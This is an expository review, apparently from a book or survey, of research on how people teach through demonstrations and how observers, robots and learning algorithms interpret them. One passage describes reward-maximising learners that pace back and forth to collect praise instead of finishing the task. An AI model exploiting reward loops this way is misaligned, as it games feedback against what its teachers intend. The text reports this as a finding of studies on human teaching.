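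To test whether the Show players were just moving more randomly, Ho and colleagues fitted two models to each player, one with only the task reward and one that also included the observer's beliefs. Adding the beliefs greatly improved predictions for the Show group but did not reliably improve them for the Do group. The average estimate of κ was 5.3 points in the Show group and 2.6 in the Do group. With κ at 5.3, taking an observer from a one-in-eight guess to certainty is worth about 4.6 points, slightly more than a player loses by stepping on two dangerous tiles. These estimates are rough, and because the Do players had no one to teach, their nonzero average suggests that κ partly reflects other quirks in how they played.

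New observers then each watched one of 464 recorded games, eight from each of the 58 players, and judged whether each colour was safe or dangerous. Ho and colleagues told half of the observers that the player knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe, and told the rest nothing about this. The design therefore varied separately whether the player had been trying to teach and whether the observer thought so.

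Watching a Show player multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 1.5, and being told that the player was communicating multiplied them by about 1.14. The paper describes these as increases in accuracy, which makes them sound larger than they are. Someone who would otherwise be right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 raises their accuracy to 82%, and multiplying by 1.14 raises it to 77%.

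Most of the benefit therefore came from what the demonstrator did rather than how the observer interpreted it. Ho and colleagues found that even a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching, learned more from Show paths than from Do paths. Telling observers that the player was communicating raised their confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as a Show demonstration did (3.3 points), but it improved their accuracy far less than the demonstration did.

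The experiment found no significant interaction between reading the player's moves pragmatically and whether the player really was showing, though one would expect a pragmatic reading to help when they were and mislead when they weren't. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate interaction, so it does not establish that it is harmless to assume the player is communicating. The observers also had to answer "safe" or "dangerous" for each colour, so they could not make the mistake that a literal observer seems most likely to make in everyday life, which is to see someone repeatedly step onto orange tiles and conclude that she likes orange.

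Another experiment in *Communication in Action* suggests that demonstrators count on observers to work out what they were trying to do. Green tiles threw a player forward two squares three times in four if they were "strong" and one time in four if they were "weak". Players lost 10 points for landing on a red tile. Among 80 players, those who were trying to show how strong the green tiles were took more jumps that might land them on red. Such a jump is informative even when it fails, because someone who expected the tiles to be weak would be unlikely to try it. An observer who only counted successful jumps would miss this. Seeing these players' demonstrations roughly doubled observers' odds of judging the tiles correctly, but telling observers that the player was communicating made no detectable difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that interpreting the moves as communication could add little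 when there were only two possibilities to choose between.

A pragmatic reading can matter more when the act is odd. In an experiment by Király, Csibra and Gergely, infants watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with the head. If the adult had first looked at the infant and called their name, infants copied the head movement more often when the adult's hands were free than when they were clutching a blanket. If the adult had not addressed the infant, the experiment detected no difference. Ho and colleagues explain this by the alternatives the adult had. An adult with free hands could have used one, so using the head in front of a pupil looks like a deliberate lesson that the head matters. An adult with occupied hands had no easier way to turn on the light, so the lesson is only that the light should be on. Their model reproduces the pattern, although they applied it to results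 that were already known.

### When the learner will act on what it learns

κ measures how much a demonstrator cares about an observer's beliefs, but it doesn't explain why she cares. Often she wants him to do something. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, note that speakers try both to change a partner's beliefs and to shape what the partner does, and that researchers had mostly modelled these aims separately.

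Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan built a model around the partner's actions in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior belief about it and learns by watching her. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn what she wants, and she has a reason to help. The model doesn't need κ, because a better-informed robot earns more for both of them.

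In one example, a person values each paperclip at θ (theta) and each staple at 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own two items, she should make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A literal robot that sees two staples learns only that θ is below 0.5. On average that means a θ of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. This is her best choice whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

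This conflicts with the usual assumption that a demonstrator is an expert doing the task as well as possible, because here a person who understands the robot will deliberately demonstrate something slightly worse. A literal robot makes the right items but wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5. A pragmatic robot would realise that she might slightly prefer either kind of item. That makes no difference to this batch, but if the robot could later make only one kind, it would know that it still had to find out which she preferred.

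Solving such a game is awkward because the person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how she chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem by proving that an optimal pair can act on just the current situation and the robot's current belief about the reward. But we can't tell from the game how a real person will behave, and in principle two players could do well with a private code that no stranger would guess.

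Fisac and colleagues address this in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) by adding a model of the person from psychology. They assume she follows the noisy-choice rule, and that the value of each action includes its effect on what the robot will believe and do. The robot uses the same rule when it applies Bayes' theorem to her actions. They then look for a solution in which each side's expectations about the other are correct. In that solution, the person is pedagogic, meaning she chooses actions partly for what they will teach, and the robot is pragmatic, meaning it takes this into account when it interprets them.

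The test case is a simulated kitchen where a person and a robot have to prepare a dish that only the person knows. Suppose the dish is either soup or salad, and both need chopped tomatoes but only the salad needs spinach. A person who wants salad and is thinking about what the robot will infer will start with the spinach. If she starts with the tomatoes, a pragmatic robot can infer that she probably wants soup, just as the observer in the park could learn from a walker who stayed off the grass. A literal robot would learn little, because tomatoes are a sensible way to start either dish. In simulations with more recipes, the pedagogic person and pragmatic robot made the right dish more than twice as often as a pair in which the person ignored what the robot would infer. The simulated people behaved exactly as the robot expected, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast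 for real kitchens.

A person who can talk could more easily say "soup". In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, Miura and Zilberstein extend planning over an observer's beliefs to cover explicit messages as well as actions.

### Praise and punishment as messages

People also teach by reacting to what a learner does. As described earlier, Jeon and colleagues treat praise and scolding as choices that reveal what a person wants, but many learning algorithms treat them as a reward to collect. In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested which of these two kinds of learner people have in mind when they teach (*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*).

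Suppose an owner wants her dog to follow a path to the house, four steps away. She praises every step along the path towards the house and ignores steps back. If the dog takes praise as a sign of what she wants, it will walk straight in and receive praise four times. If it wants as much praise as possible and has ten steps, it can pace back and forth before going in and receive praise seven times. With no limit on steps, it should never go in. The owner has created what the paper calls a positive reward cycle, a loop that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain.

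An owner who expected the dog to step back and forth to earn more praise could prevent this by praising it only when it entered the house, or by punishing each step back enough to cancel the praise for going forward. The question is whether people do either.

In the first experiment, 39 people responded to single moves by a series of virtual dogs, on a scale running from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Ho and colleagues also asked them which sequences of treats, praise, scolding and shocks a dog would like overall. According to those answers, 36 of the 39 had responded in ways that created at least one loop of moves a dog would enjoy repeating. The result hardly changed when other participants used a scale made up only of words, such as praise and scolding, or only of physical rewards and punishments. So the finding does not seem to depend on people seeing praise as communication and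 treats as reward.

Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the communication theory predicted. Another sixteen rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, which neither theory had predicted. These sixteen may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson, or describing which tiles were allowed. A learner that took every reward to mean "that was the right next move" would misread their rewards whenever it turned back along the path.

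People might also have meant to withdraw the rewards once the dog had learned. In a later experiment, a dog improved over several days and then performed perfectly for a week, whatever feedback it received. Participants reduced their rewards over time, and by the end the total value of one six-step loop was no longer clearly different from zero. But they were still rewarding the steps along the way, so shorter loops may have remained. A teacher worried about loops would also have had little reason to wait so long to reduce the rewards.

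In the clearest test, people used feedback to train learning algorithms. Some of the algorithms were designed to collect as much reward as possible, while others used Bayes' rule to infer the behaviour that the teacher wanted.

People taught both kinds of algorithm to stay on the path. The algorithms that treated feedback as a message usually learned to enter the house as well, while the reward collectors tended to walk back and forth outside. The reward collectors could learn the whole task, and did so in simulations where a teacher rewarded them only for reaching the goal and punished wrong turns. Human teachers didn't change their approach when it failed. They gave the reward collectors at least as much for the intermediate steps as they gave the others, and sometimes slightly more. Reward collectors that were better at finding the most rewarding behaviour were generally harder to train.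 The results were similar when the learner appeared as a small boy who had to keep off a white carpet.

The teachers knew that all of these learners were virtual, so people may adjust more to a real dog that has learned to beg. Still, the results are fairly strong evidence against treating a person's praise as what they want a system to maximise. Praise for a step along the path usually shows that the step was right given where the learner was going, not that the teacher wants it repeated for its own sake.

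Punishment can also carry different messages. Mott and Solomon (2025) compared punishments directed at what someone did with punishments directed at the kind of person they are. When recipients mistook one kind for the other, observers predicted their future behaviour from the kind they believed they had received, not the kind they had received. The predictions seemed to differ because of what observers thought the recipients had learned.

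## Deciding whether an action was meant to communicate

An observer who sees the walker in the park keep to the pavement can easily interpret her behaviour if he knows whether she is teaching him. Outside an experiment, nobody tells him, so he has to judge from the walk itself and from her other behaviour, such as catching his eye before she sets off.

When a person catches an observer's eye, that is evidence that she has an audience in mind. Her movement can also be evidence that she is trying to tell the observer something, if no physical goal would explain why she moves as she does.

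### Signs of address

Eye contact and the use of someone's name are the clearest signs that they are being addressed, and young children respond to both. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Butler and Markman in which four-year-olds saw an adult either drop a magnetic block on some paperclips by accident, put it there on purpose without comment, or put it there on purpose after telling the child to watch. The children who had been told to watch explored the block for longer and tried more often to pick things up with it. Putting the block there on purpose without comment had no more effect than dropping it. So an act can be clearly deliberate without seeming to be for the observer's benefit.

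*Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* (Bas and Mascaro, 2023) describes a study by Hirai and colleagues in which ten-month-olds watched an adult hold out an object. The infants remembered what the object looked like only if the adult's movement was both exaggerated for no physical reason and directed towards them.

Knowing that she is being watched is weaker evidence that a person means to communicate than eye contact is. If a woman crossing a park thinks she is alone, an observer can rule out that she is addressing him, but if she knows he is there, she may still just be crossing the park. Even eye contact doesn't show which part of an act carries the message. When someone looks at you, walks towards you and waves, you have to work out that the message is the wave and not the walking. Familiarity with waving helps, but adults can also recognise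 unfamiliar gestures without any eye contact.

### Movements that no worldly goal explains

Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, suggest how. They propose that people expect a communicative movement to make it obvious, and quickly, that its purpose is not to change the physical world. Their model asks how well worldly goals, such as reaching a door or picking up a cup, would explain what the person did:

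P(some worldly goal | movement) ∝ P(some worldly goal) × Σ [P(movement | goal) × P(goal)]

The Σ means that the observer adds up the bracket for every worldly goal the person might have. For each goal, the observer estimates how likely someone with that goal would be to move this way, and weights that by how likely the goal was to begin with. The lower the total, the more communicative the movement should look.

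Suppose a woman is in a room with a door and a window, and she is equally likely to be heading for either. She takes a straight path that someone going to the door would take with probability 0.6 and someone going to the window with probability 0.02. The overall probability of this path is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.31. Suppose instead that she takes two steps forward and two steps back, then does it again. If someone with either goal would do this with probability 0.001, the overall probability is 0.001, about 300 times lower. The observer can update this probability after every step. It drops early if she doubles back, while a path that drifts towards the door and stops short looks normal until near the end.

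Royka and colleagues call movements with a low total "rare". A movement can be inefficient without being rare. People on their way somewhere often turn back for their keys or swerve round a puddle, even though this takes longer than necessary. A thumbs-up is rare in their sense, however often people do it, because hardly any physical task requires that hand position. Repetition is a particularly simple way to make a movement rare, since going back and forth changes nothing.

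Bayes' rule also needs the probability of the movement if the person were communicating, which the formula leaves out. Someone dancing alone in her kitchen also moves in ways that no worldly goal explains. Royka and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when neither a worldly goal nor a message is plausible, people conclude that the person simply wanted to make the movement.

### Testing the idea with paths and gestures

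In the first experiment, Royka and colleagues showed 30 Americans a dot moving around a screen and told them it was an anthropologist walking on an island, who was either doing jobs there or communicating with a helicopter overhead. Participants rated 23 paths from 1 (definitely not communicating) to 7 (definitely communicating). The researchers roughly estimated how rare each path was by dividing the shortest distance between its start and end by the distance she walked, then subtracting the result from 1. A straight line scores 0, and walking 30 metres to end up 10 metres away scores 0.67. These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the average ratings, and 0.87 when another 30 people did the same task. In a second experiment, a path's rating rose by about 1.4 points each time it retraced itself, even though the total distance stayed the same.

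In the third experiment, the anthropologist took the same path either across open ground or between lakes that left no other route. Average ratings fell from 4.64 on open ground to 2.99 between the lakes, with a similar drop in the replication. A path's shape alone therefore doesn't make it look communicative, because people are less inclined to see a message when the surroundings explain the shape.

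The tornado that turned the cartoon animal in Bohn and Frank's study had a similar effect, and participants stopped treating the table the animal faced as informative. The animal still asked for the toy aloud in the same words, so they had no reason to doubt that it was making a request. They seem to have treated the request as deliberate and the turn as an accident, which suggests that people can decide separately which parts of an act are meant to communicate. The inference also depended on the animal knowing its options. In another experiment, participants picked the expected toy in 67% of trials when the animal could see both tables, but in only 51%, close to chance, when a barrier hid one of them.

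Participants might have called the strange paths communicative only because they couldn't think of another explanation. To check this, Royka and colleagues showed the paths to new participants without mentioning communication, and asked them to think of an explanation for each path and rate how hard that was. Rarer paths were not reliably harder to explain (correlation 0.10). The replication is less reassuring than the paper suggests. Its correlation was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.83), although a second analysis of the same data found no reliable effect. Failure to think of alternatives is probably not the main reason the original participants called the paths communicative, but it may contribute.

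The full model, which adds up the worldly goals, correlated at 0.77 with the ratings from the first experiment. This is no better than the rough measure, so the experiment doesn't show that people distinguish rare paths from inefficient ones in the way the model does. The correlation also uses only the model's belief at the end of each path, so it can't show whether speed matters. The evidence that speed matters comes from the model's errors. People gave higher ratings than the model predicted to paths that retraced themselves back to the start, and lower ratings to paths that wandered towards one corner and could at first have been heading somewhere. Without those six paths, the correlation rises to 0.90. This fits the theory, but Royka and colleagues found the pattern in the errors and did not test it by adding speed to the model and trying it on new paths.

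They then filmed a woman who paused while stirring a bowl to make a hand movement, such as wiping her hands. In some versions she made the movement where it would achieve nothing, in some she made it three times, and in some she did both. The videos never showed her eyes. Making the movement in a useless place raised ratings by about 1.6 points, and repeating it raised them by 0.8 to 1.3 points. Other people's ratings of how weird the movements looked followed a different pattern, so participants were not just labelling odd movements as messages.

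Royka and colleagues also tested the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Participants saw an ordinary movement beside an altered one and were asked which was communicative. The Tsimane' chose the useless movement 56% of the time and the repeated one 63% of the time, compared with 84% and 91% for American students. The Tsimane' results are reliably above the 50% expected from guessing, but not by much. The two groups differed less when asked whether anyone else was in the room with the woman. Tsimane' participants said yes for 79% of the movements that were both useless and repeated, and for 32% of the ordinary ones, compared with 95% and 25% among Americans. However, Royka and colleagues excluded 26 Tsimane' participants and five Americans from this test for giving the same answer to every video.

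Most of these participants expected messages, because the instructions said that the person would be communicating about half the time. In daily life the share is surely lower, and people may need stronger evidence to infer a message. One experiment avoided this problem by simply asking what the woman was doing. Of the answers that named either a worldly goal or a message, 81% of the Americans' and 62% of the Tsimane' answers described the useless, repeated movements as messages. However, the instructions had included an example of someone pointing, so the participants did not think of communication entirely on their own.

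People who want to communicate also make use of what others expect. Buidze, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication*, had pairs of people play a game on a grid. The sender moved a token to her own goal and, on the way, had to show her partner, without speaking, where his goal was. Both earned more if she used fewer steps. The most common solution was to leave the direct route, enter his goal square and step back out. Her partner then found the square 87% of the time in one sample and 88% in another. When she passed through it without doubling back, he found it 42% and 29% of the time. These rates are not quite comparable, because senders often passed straight through when the partner's goal lay on their direct route, where it was harder to pick out.

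In the model that best matched the senders' messages, senders chose surprising steps on purpose. The model measured surprise against the expectations that a moving object keeps its direction and that the sender is heading for her own goal. Partners' pupils also widened more at the steps the model rated as more surprising. But these players already knew that every path contained a message, so they only had to use surprise to find where in the path it was. Surprise is weaker evidence that a stranger is communicating at all, since accidents also surprise people.

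### Messages that also get something done

Checking whether an action lacks a worldly goal works well for waves and nods, but it can miss a teaching demonstration, which also gets something done. A cook who washes her hands to show a novice how still ends up with clean hands. Royka and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments treated worldly and communicative goals as alternatives, although someone hammering in front of an apprentice may be both driving in a nail and showing how to do it. People can also use a worldly goal to disguise a signal. Ethnographers have described people who scratch an eye with the middle finger so that they can deny having meant anything by it.

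Some signals don't look unusual. Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger (2023), in *Guiding Inference*, asked 80 people to move across a grid to one of three fruits. In half the conditions, players knew that an audience would watch their moves and try to guess the fruit as early as possible. About 94% of all paths were as short as possible, and an audience made no reliable difference to this. But among the shortest paths, players with an audience tended to choose ones that showed sooner which fruit they were heading for.

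In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues prove that someone who is showing will favour such paths even when every path reaches the goal. Suppose two routes lead to an apple, and a person who wants it takes each with probability 0.5. A person who wants a pear takes the left route with probability 0.1 and the right with probability 0.4. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, an observer should be 83% sure that a person who goes left wants the apple, but only 56% sure if she goes right. She should therefore go left if she wants the observer to know her goal. Yet the total over worldly goals is 0.30 for the left route and 0.45 for the right, a far smaller difference than the 300-fold drop for pacing back and forth.

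In a second experiment, 41 people watched 24 of the fruit paths and rated how likely each player was to have been signalling. Their average ratings correlated at 0.65 with the share of times that a path had come from players with an audience. They could therefore partly tell who was signalling, but they knew in advance that some players were. Royka and colleagues leave open whether anyone would suspect it unprompted. Sometimes the person signalling would prefer that nobody suspected it. In their example, a woman walking quickly behind a stranger at night crosses the road early so that he won't feel followed. She is trying to change what he believes, but she doesn't need him to recognise this.

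Gong, Jiang and colleagues challenge the missing-goal account more directly in *Communicating through Acting*. They filmed an actress making the same movement, such as drinking from a mug, with the object in her hand, left on the table, or absent. Thirty students rated the clips most communicative when the object was on the table, with an average of 5.29 out of 7, compared with 4.23 when she held it and 3.87 when it was absent. If a missing goal were all that mattered, the clips without an object should have rated highest. The students could name the action 85% of the time when the object was on the table, but only 42% when it was absent. Gong and colleagues conclude that an act looks most communicative when viewers can recognise a worldly goal and also see that the person isn't achieving it.

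The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Gong and colleagues asked students how communicative each clip was without defining the word, so some may have rated how clearly it got an idea across. The participants who watched the woman with the bowl knew that her gestures came from an unfamiliar culture, so they had no reason to expect to understand them. Observers have to recognise the action in a mime to understand its message, but they can tell that a foreign gesture is a message without knowing what it means.

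### Judging what someone values and whether they mean to inform

An observer can infer what a person values and whether her action was meant to communicate, without settling the second question first. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues describe an "uncertain pragmatic observer" that uses Bayes' rule to compare every combination of what the person values and whether she means to inform.

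Suppose the observer in the park thinks there is an even chance that the grass is forbidden and, independently, an even chance that the walker is teaching. As before, when the grass is permitted, a walker who isn't teaching takes it half the time, and one who is teaching always takes it. The observer sees the walker take the pavement.

| Grass | Walker | Probability beforehand | Probability that she takes the pavement | Product |
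|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Not teaching | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Permitted | Teaching | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbidden | Not teaching | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Forbidden | Teaching | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

The products add up to 5/8. The two rows with forbidden grass make up 4/5 of that, so he should be 80% sure that the grass is forbidden. This is between the 67% of a literal observer and the 100% of an observer who is sure she is teaching. His belief that she is teaching drops from 50% to 40%.

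This calculation can easily include signs that she is addressing him. If she catches his eye first, and this makes him 90% sure that she is teaching, then seeing her take the pavement should make him 95% sure that the grass is forbidden.

The same calculation can detect signals that a search for missing goals would not. If she walks on the grass, he learns that it is permitted, and his belief that she is teaching rises from 50% to 67%. After five such walks in a row, it reaches 97%, even though each walk was a good way to cross the park. But he has assumed that a walker who isn't teaching doesn't mind which route she takes. If she just likes walking on grass, he will wrongly conclude that she is teaching unless he allows for that preference.

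Ho and colleagues ran a computer model of this kind of observer on the paths players took in their coloured-tile game. When players had been asked to show which colours were safe, the probability the model gave to the correct set of safe colours was 0.23 higher on average than when they were only trying to earn points. The probability it gave to the player meaning to inform was only 0.09 higher. The paths alone therefore gave the model some evidence of the intention to teach, but much better evidence of which colours were safe.

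### Which cues remain in text, clicks and code edits

None of these experiments used typed requests, clicks or edits to code, so applying their findings to those involves some guesswork. Typed text has no eye contact or gesture, but someone who writes to an assistant is clearly addressing it. Bohn and Frank point out that people almost always produce words intentionally, whereas a glance or a turn of the body may be a by-product of something else. Royka and colleagues suggest that people in a signed conversation already expect movements to carry meaning and can concentrate on working out what they mean. An assistant reading a typed request is in a similar position. The main exception is text the user pastes in, such as an email, whose author was addressing someone else.

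Unexpected behaviour can still be informative in text. Buidze and colleagues note that needless wordiness can convey something extra because listeners expect speakers to be brief. Repetition is harder to interpret, since a user who sends the same request twice may be stressing it or may think the first one didn't go through.

Clicks show almost no sign of being addressed to anyone, and nearly all of them have an obvious practical goal, such as opening a page. Even a burst of repeated clicks has a good practical explanation if the page is slow. The cue most likely to remain useful is whether the user knows they are being watched, because a user who knows that a system learns from clicks may choose some of them to influence it.

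Code edits provide more evidence of whether an action was meant to communicate. Programmers write comments and change notes for other people to read, and some edits, such as giving a variable a clearer name, leave the program's behaviour unchanged and mainly help the next reader. However, formatting tools also make edits like this, so the lack of a practical goal is only weak evidence that an edit was meant to communicate.

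People can also read a message in an arrangement of objects when the person who arranged them is absent. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026), 60 people placed identical-looking keys on trays to help a stranger work out which doors the keys opened. Another 50 people then interpreted the arrangements. In one room, a key lay on a tray equally far from two doors. People inferred that it opened the second door, because a helpful designer would have put a key for the first door on one of the trays to the left. A model that included this reasoning about the designer predicted people's interpretations slightly better than one that considered only distance (correlations of 0.95 and 0.91).

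Those people knew that someone had arranged the room to help them, but an assistant looking at an edit often doesn't know whether the edit was meant to help it. If a programmer corrects one date format by hand and leaves nine others alone, she may be showing the assistant what to do with the rest, or she may have needed only that one corrected.

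## Choosing a default when the person's intent is unknown

When a programmer corrects one of ten dates, an assistant has to decide what to do about the other nine without knowing whether she meant the correction as an example. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether a literal or a pragmatic reading does less harm when it is wrong.

A pragmatic observer becomes overconfident when the person isn't teaching. For example, he might see a walker happen to keep to the pavement and feel certain that the grass is forbidden. A literal observer makes the opposite mistake with a teacher and learns less than she was trying to tell him. Milli and Dragan prove that the pragmatic observer's mistake is at least as bad as the literal observer's, whatever the task.

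### Ranking the four pairings

Milli and Dragan treat the person and the observer as partners in a game with a shared score. The score can be the accuracy of the observer's inference, or how well things turn out when he acts on it. The person either teaches or acts literally, meaning that she just does the task, and the observer is either pragmatic or literal. If U(person, observer) is the average score of a pairing, then

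U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The proof uses two definitions. An observer's best response to a person is the way of interpreting her that gives the highest score. A person's improving response to an observer is a way of acting that scores at least as well with him as what she did before. Each inequality then takes one line:

1. The pragmatic observer is the best response to a teaching person, so the literal observer cannot score higher with her.
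2. Teaching is an improving response to the literal observer, so he scores at least as well with a teaching person as with a literal one.
3. The literal observer is the best response to a literal person, so the pragmatic observer cannot score higher with her.

The theorem holds even if the person teaches badly and is irrational in any way, as long as her teaching leaves the literal observer no worse off than if she had just done the task. The requirements for the observer are much stricter, because he needs an accurate model of each kind of person for his interpretation to be a best response. The two must also want the same thing, so the theorem doesn't cover the lunch guest who orders the vegetarian dish to seem virtuous.

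The ranking allows ties, and it doesn't show how much each mistake costs or how often people teach. An observer needs to know both to choose a default. If p is the probability that the person is teaching, a pragmatic default does better on average when

p × [U(teaching, pragmatic) − U(teaching, literal)] > (1 − p) × [U(literal, literal) − U(literal, pragmatic)]

Neither bracket can be negative, but either can be larger than the other. So the theorem supports a literal default for someone who wants to limit the damage from a wrong guess, but not necessarily for someone with good reason to expect the person to be teaching.

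### The case for reading pragmatically

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply to Milli and Dragan in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked one block on another. Each will add one more, and the person goes first. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. They earn a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

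Suppose the robot starts out 20% sure that she wants the wide shape. She does want it, so she puts her block at the side. A literal robot assumes that someone who wanted the tall shape would also start at the side half the time. Its belief in the wide shape therefore rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3, and it puts its own block on top, which completes the tall shape. If she had started on top, the robot would have completed the tall shape by adding a block at the side, so she can't get the wide shape whatever she does. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, since this calculation already treats her as perfectly rational. The same happens whenever the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is below 1/3.

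A pragmatic robot expects someone who wants the tall shape to start by placing a block on top, because even a literal robot would understand that move. It therefore takes a block at the side as a sign that she wants the wide shape, and adds another beside it. She can now get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this extra control is valuable even if the robot's model of her is wrong.

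The control comes at a price, which their example allows us to calculate. These are the average scores when the robot starts out 20% sure of the wide shape:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person who teaches | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Person who doesn't teach | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The pragmatic robot does worse for people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side, without thinking about what the robot will infer. In this example, it does better overall only if more than half of people teach. That threshold falls to 14% if the robot initially gives the wide shape a 30% probability, and rises to 98% if it initially gives it 1%. A pragmatic default is therefore riskiest when it would overturn a strong, well-founded expectation.

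People may also have little reason to teach in the way the robot expects. If the robot is 1% sure of the wide shape and its choices are as noisy as in most of the paper's plots, someone who wants the tall shape gains less than 0.02 points by starting on top. Under the noisy-choice rule, she would need a β of about 170 to start there 95% of the time. The argument from control seems strongest for a robot that someone uses every day, because she can discover that starting on top gets her the tall shape, while a stranger has only one try. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulation, so how quickly real people would learn this is an open question.

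Another argument for pragmatic reading is that it helps most when there is little evidence. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani trained pairs of artificial agents, a teacher and a learner, to stack blocks. Suppose the goal is to have the blue block next to the green one, and a red block is already beside the green one. Moving the blue block would leave it unclear which neighbour mattered, so a good teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead. Pairs in which the teacher was trained to avoid such ambiguity and the learner to resolve it learned faster than ordinary pairs, especially from few demonstrations. But the teachers' demonstrations were always meant to teach, so the experiment shows that a pragmatic default helps when it is right, not how often it will be right.

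### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested both defaults on the coloured-tile game in which Ho and colleagues had asked some players only to earn points and others also to show a partner which colours were safe. A literal and a pragmatic program each inferred from the recorded moves which of the eight reward functions the player had. The programs' models of playing and teaching used the settings that Ho and colleagues had found to match people's moves most closely.

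As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic program did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal program did with people who were. Surprisingly, the pragmatic program also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that reading teachers pragmatically brought no detectable benefit. The pragmatic program did better with simulated teachers who followed the teaching model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers differed from the model.

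Milli and Dragan suspected that some people who had been asked to teach were really just playing. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of players who were only earning points, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When they simulated a group with this mixture of teaching and playing, the pragmatic program's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal program's hardly changed.

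They also considered players who switch between teaching and playing from one move to the next. For the group, the best estimate was that people made half their moves in each way. The pragmatic program was right 97% of the time with simulated players who all had this even split. When each simulated player had the mixture that best fitted one real player, accuracy again fell to 90%, because people differed a lot. Even a model with 1% of one kind of move and 99% of the other fitted far better than either pure model, probably because each pure model gives almost no probability to some moves that people make.

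Milli and Dragan think mixed behaviour is only part of the explanation. In these simulations the pragmatic program lost about ten percentage points but still beat the literal one, whereas with real teachers it had no lead. People must also depart from the teaching model in ways nobody has identified, and these departures hurt the pragmatic program more. They consider this the better reason to prefer a literal default, because a designer can allow for a known mixture but not for an unknown error.

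This is decent evidence against that particular pragmatic program, but weaker evidence against pragmatic reading in general, because it comes from one game and one model of teaching. Human observers of the same game did slightly better when told that the player was communicating, perhaps because people have a looser idea of what teaching looks like.

### Why a better model of behaviour may not help

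Milli and Dragan tried giving the pragmatic observer a more accurate model of how people teach, the move-by-move mixture. It predicted people's moves much better than the pure teaching model, but the observer's guesses about the reward did not improve. They then proved that a model can predict behaviour better and yet be worse for inferring what people want.

Their example has nine data points, which we can think of as lunch orders from diners whose tastes are known:

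| Diners who like | Salad | Pasta | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild food | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Spicy food | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A matches these proportions exactly, so it predicts that people who like spicy food order pasta 1/3 of the time and curry 2/3 of the time. Model B swaps those two figures and is otherwise the same. Model A is clearly the better predictor, because it gives the nine orders a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ = 0.0033, while Model B gives them (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ = 0.0008.

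Now suppose an observer sees only the orders and has to infer each diner's taste, starting from even odds. Salad and curry give the taste away under both models, so only the three pasta orders matter. Under Model A, both kinds of diner order pasta equally often, and the observer stays at 1/2 for each. The probability he gives to the three true tastes is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Under Model B, a pasta order is twice as likely to come from someone who likes spicy food. The observer then gives the three true tastes a probability of (1/3) × (2/3)² = 0.148, so the worse predictor gives the better inference. (Milli and Dragan's paper has a misprint here. It gives the last exponent as 3, which would make the figure 0.099 and reverse the claim.)

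Model B does better in this example because its error cancels the error in the observer's starting belief. He starts from even odds that a diner likes spicy food, although six of the nine diners do. If he started from 2/3, Model A would also give 0.148. But even when the starting belief is right, a model can predict behaviour badly and still lead to correct inferences, because Bayes' rule depends only on how much likelier an act is under one hypothesis than under another. For example, a model that makes pasta twice as popular as it really is with both groups will predict lunches badly, but the observer will still draw the right conclusion from every pasta order.

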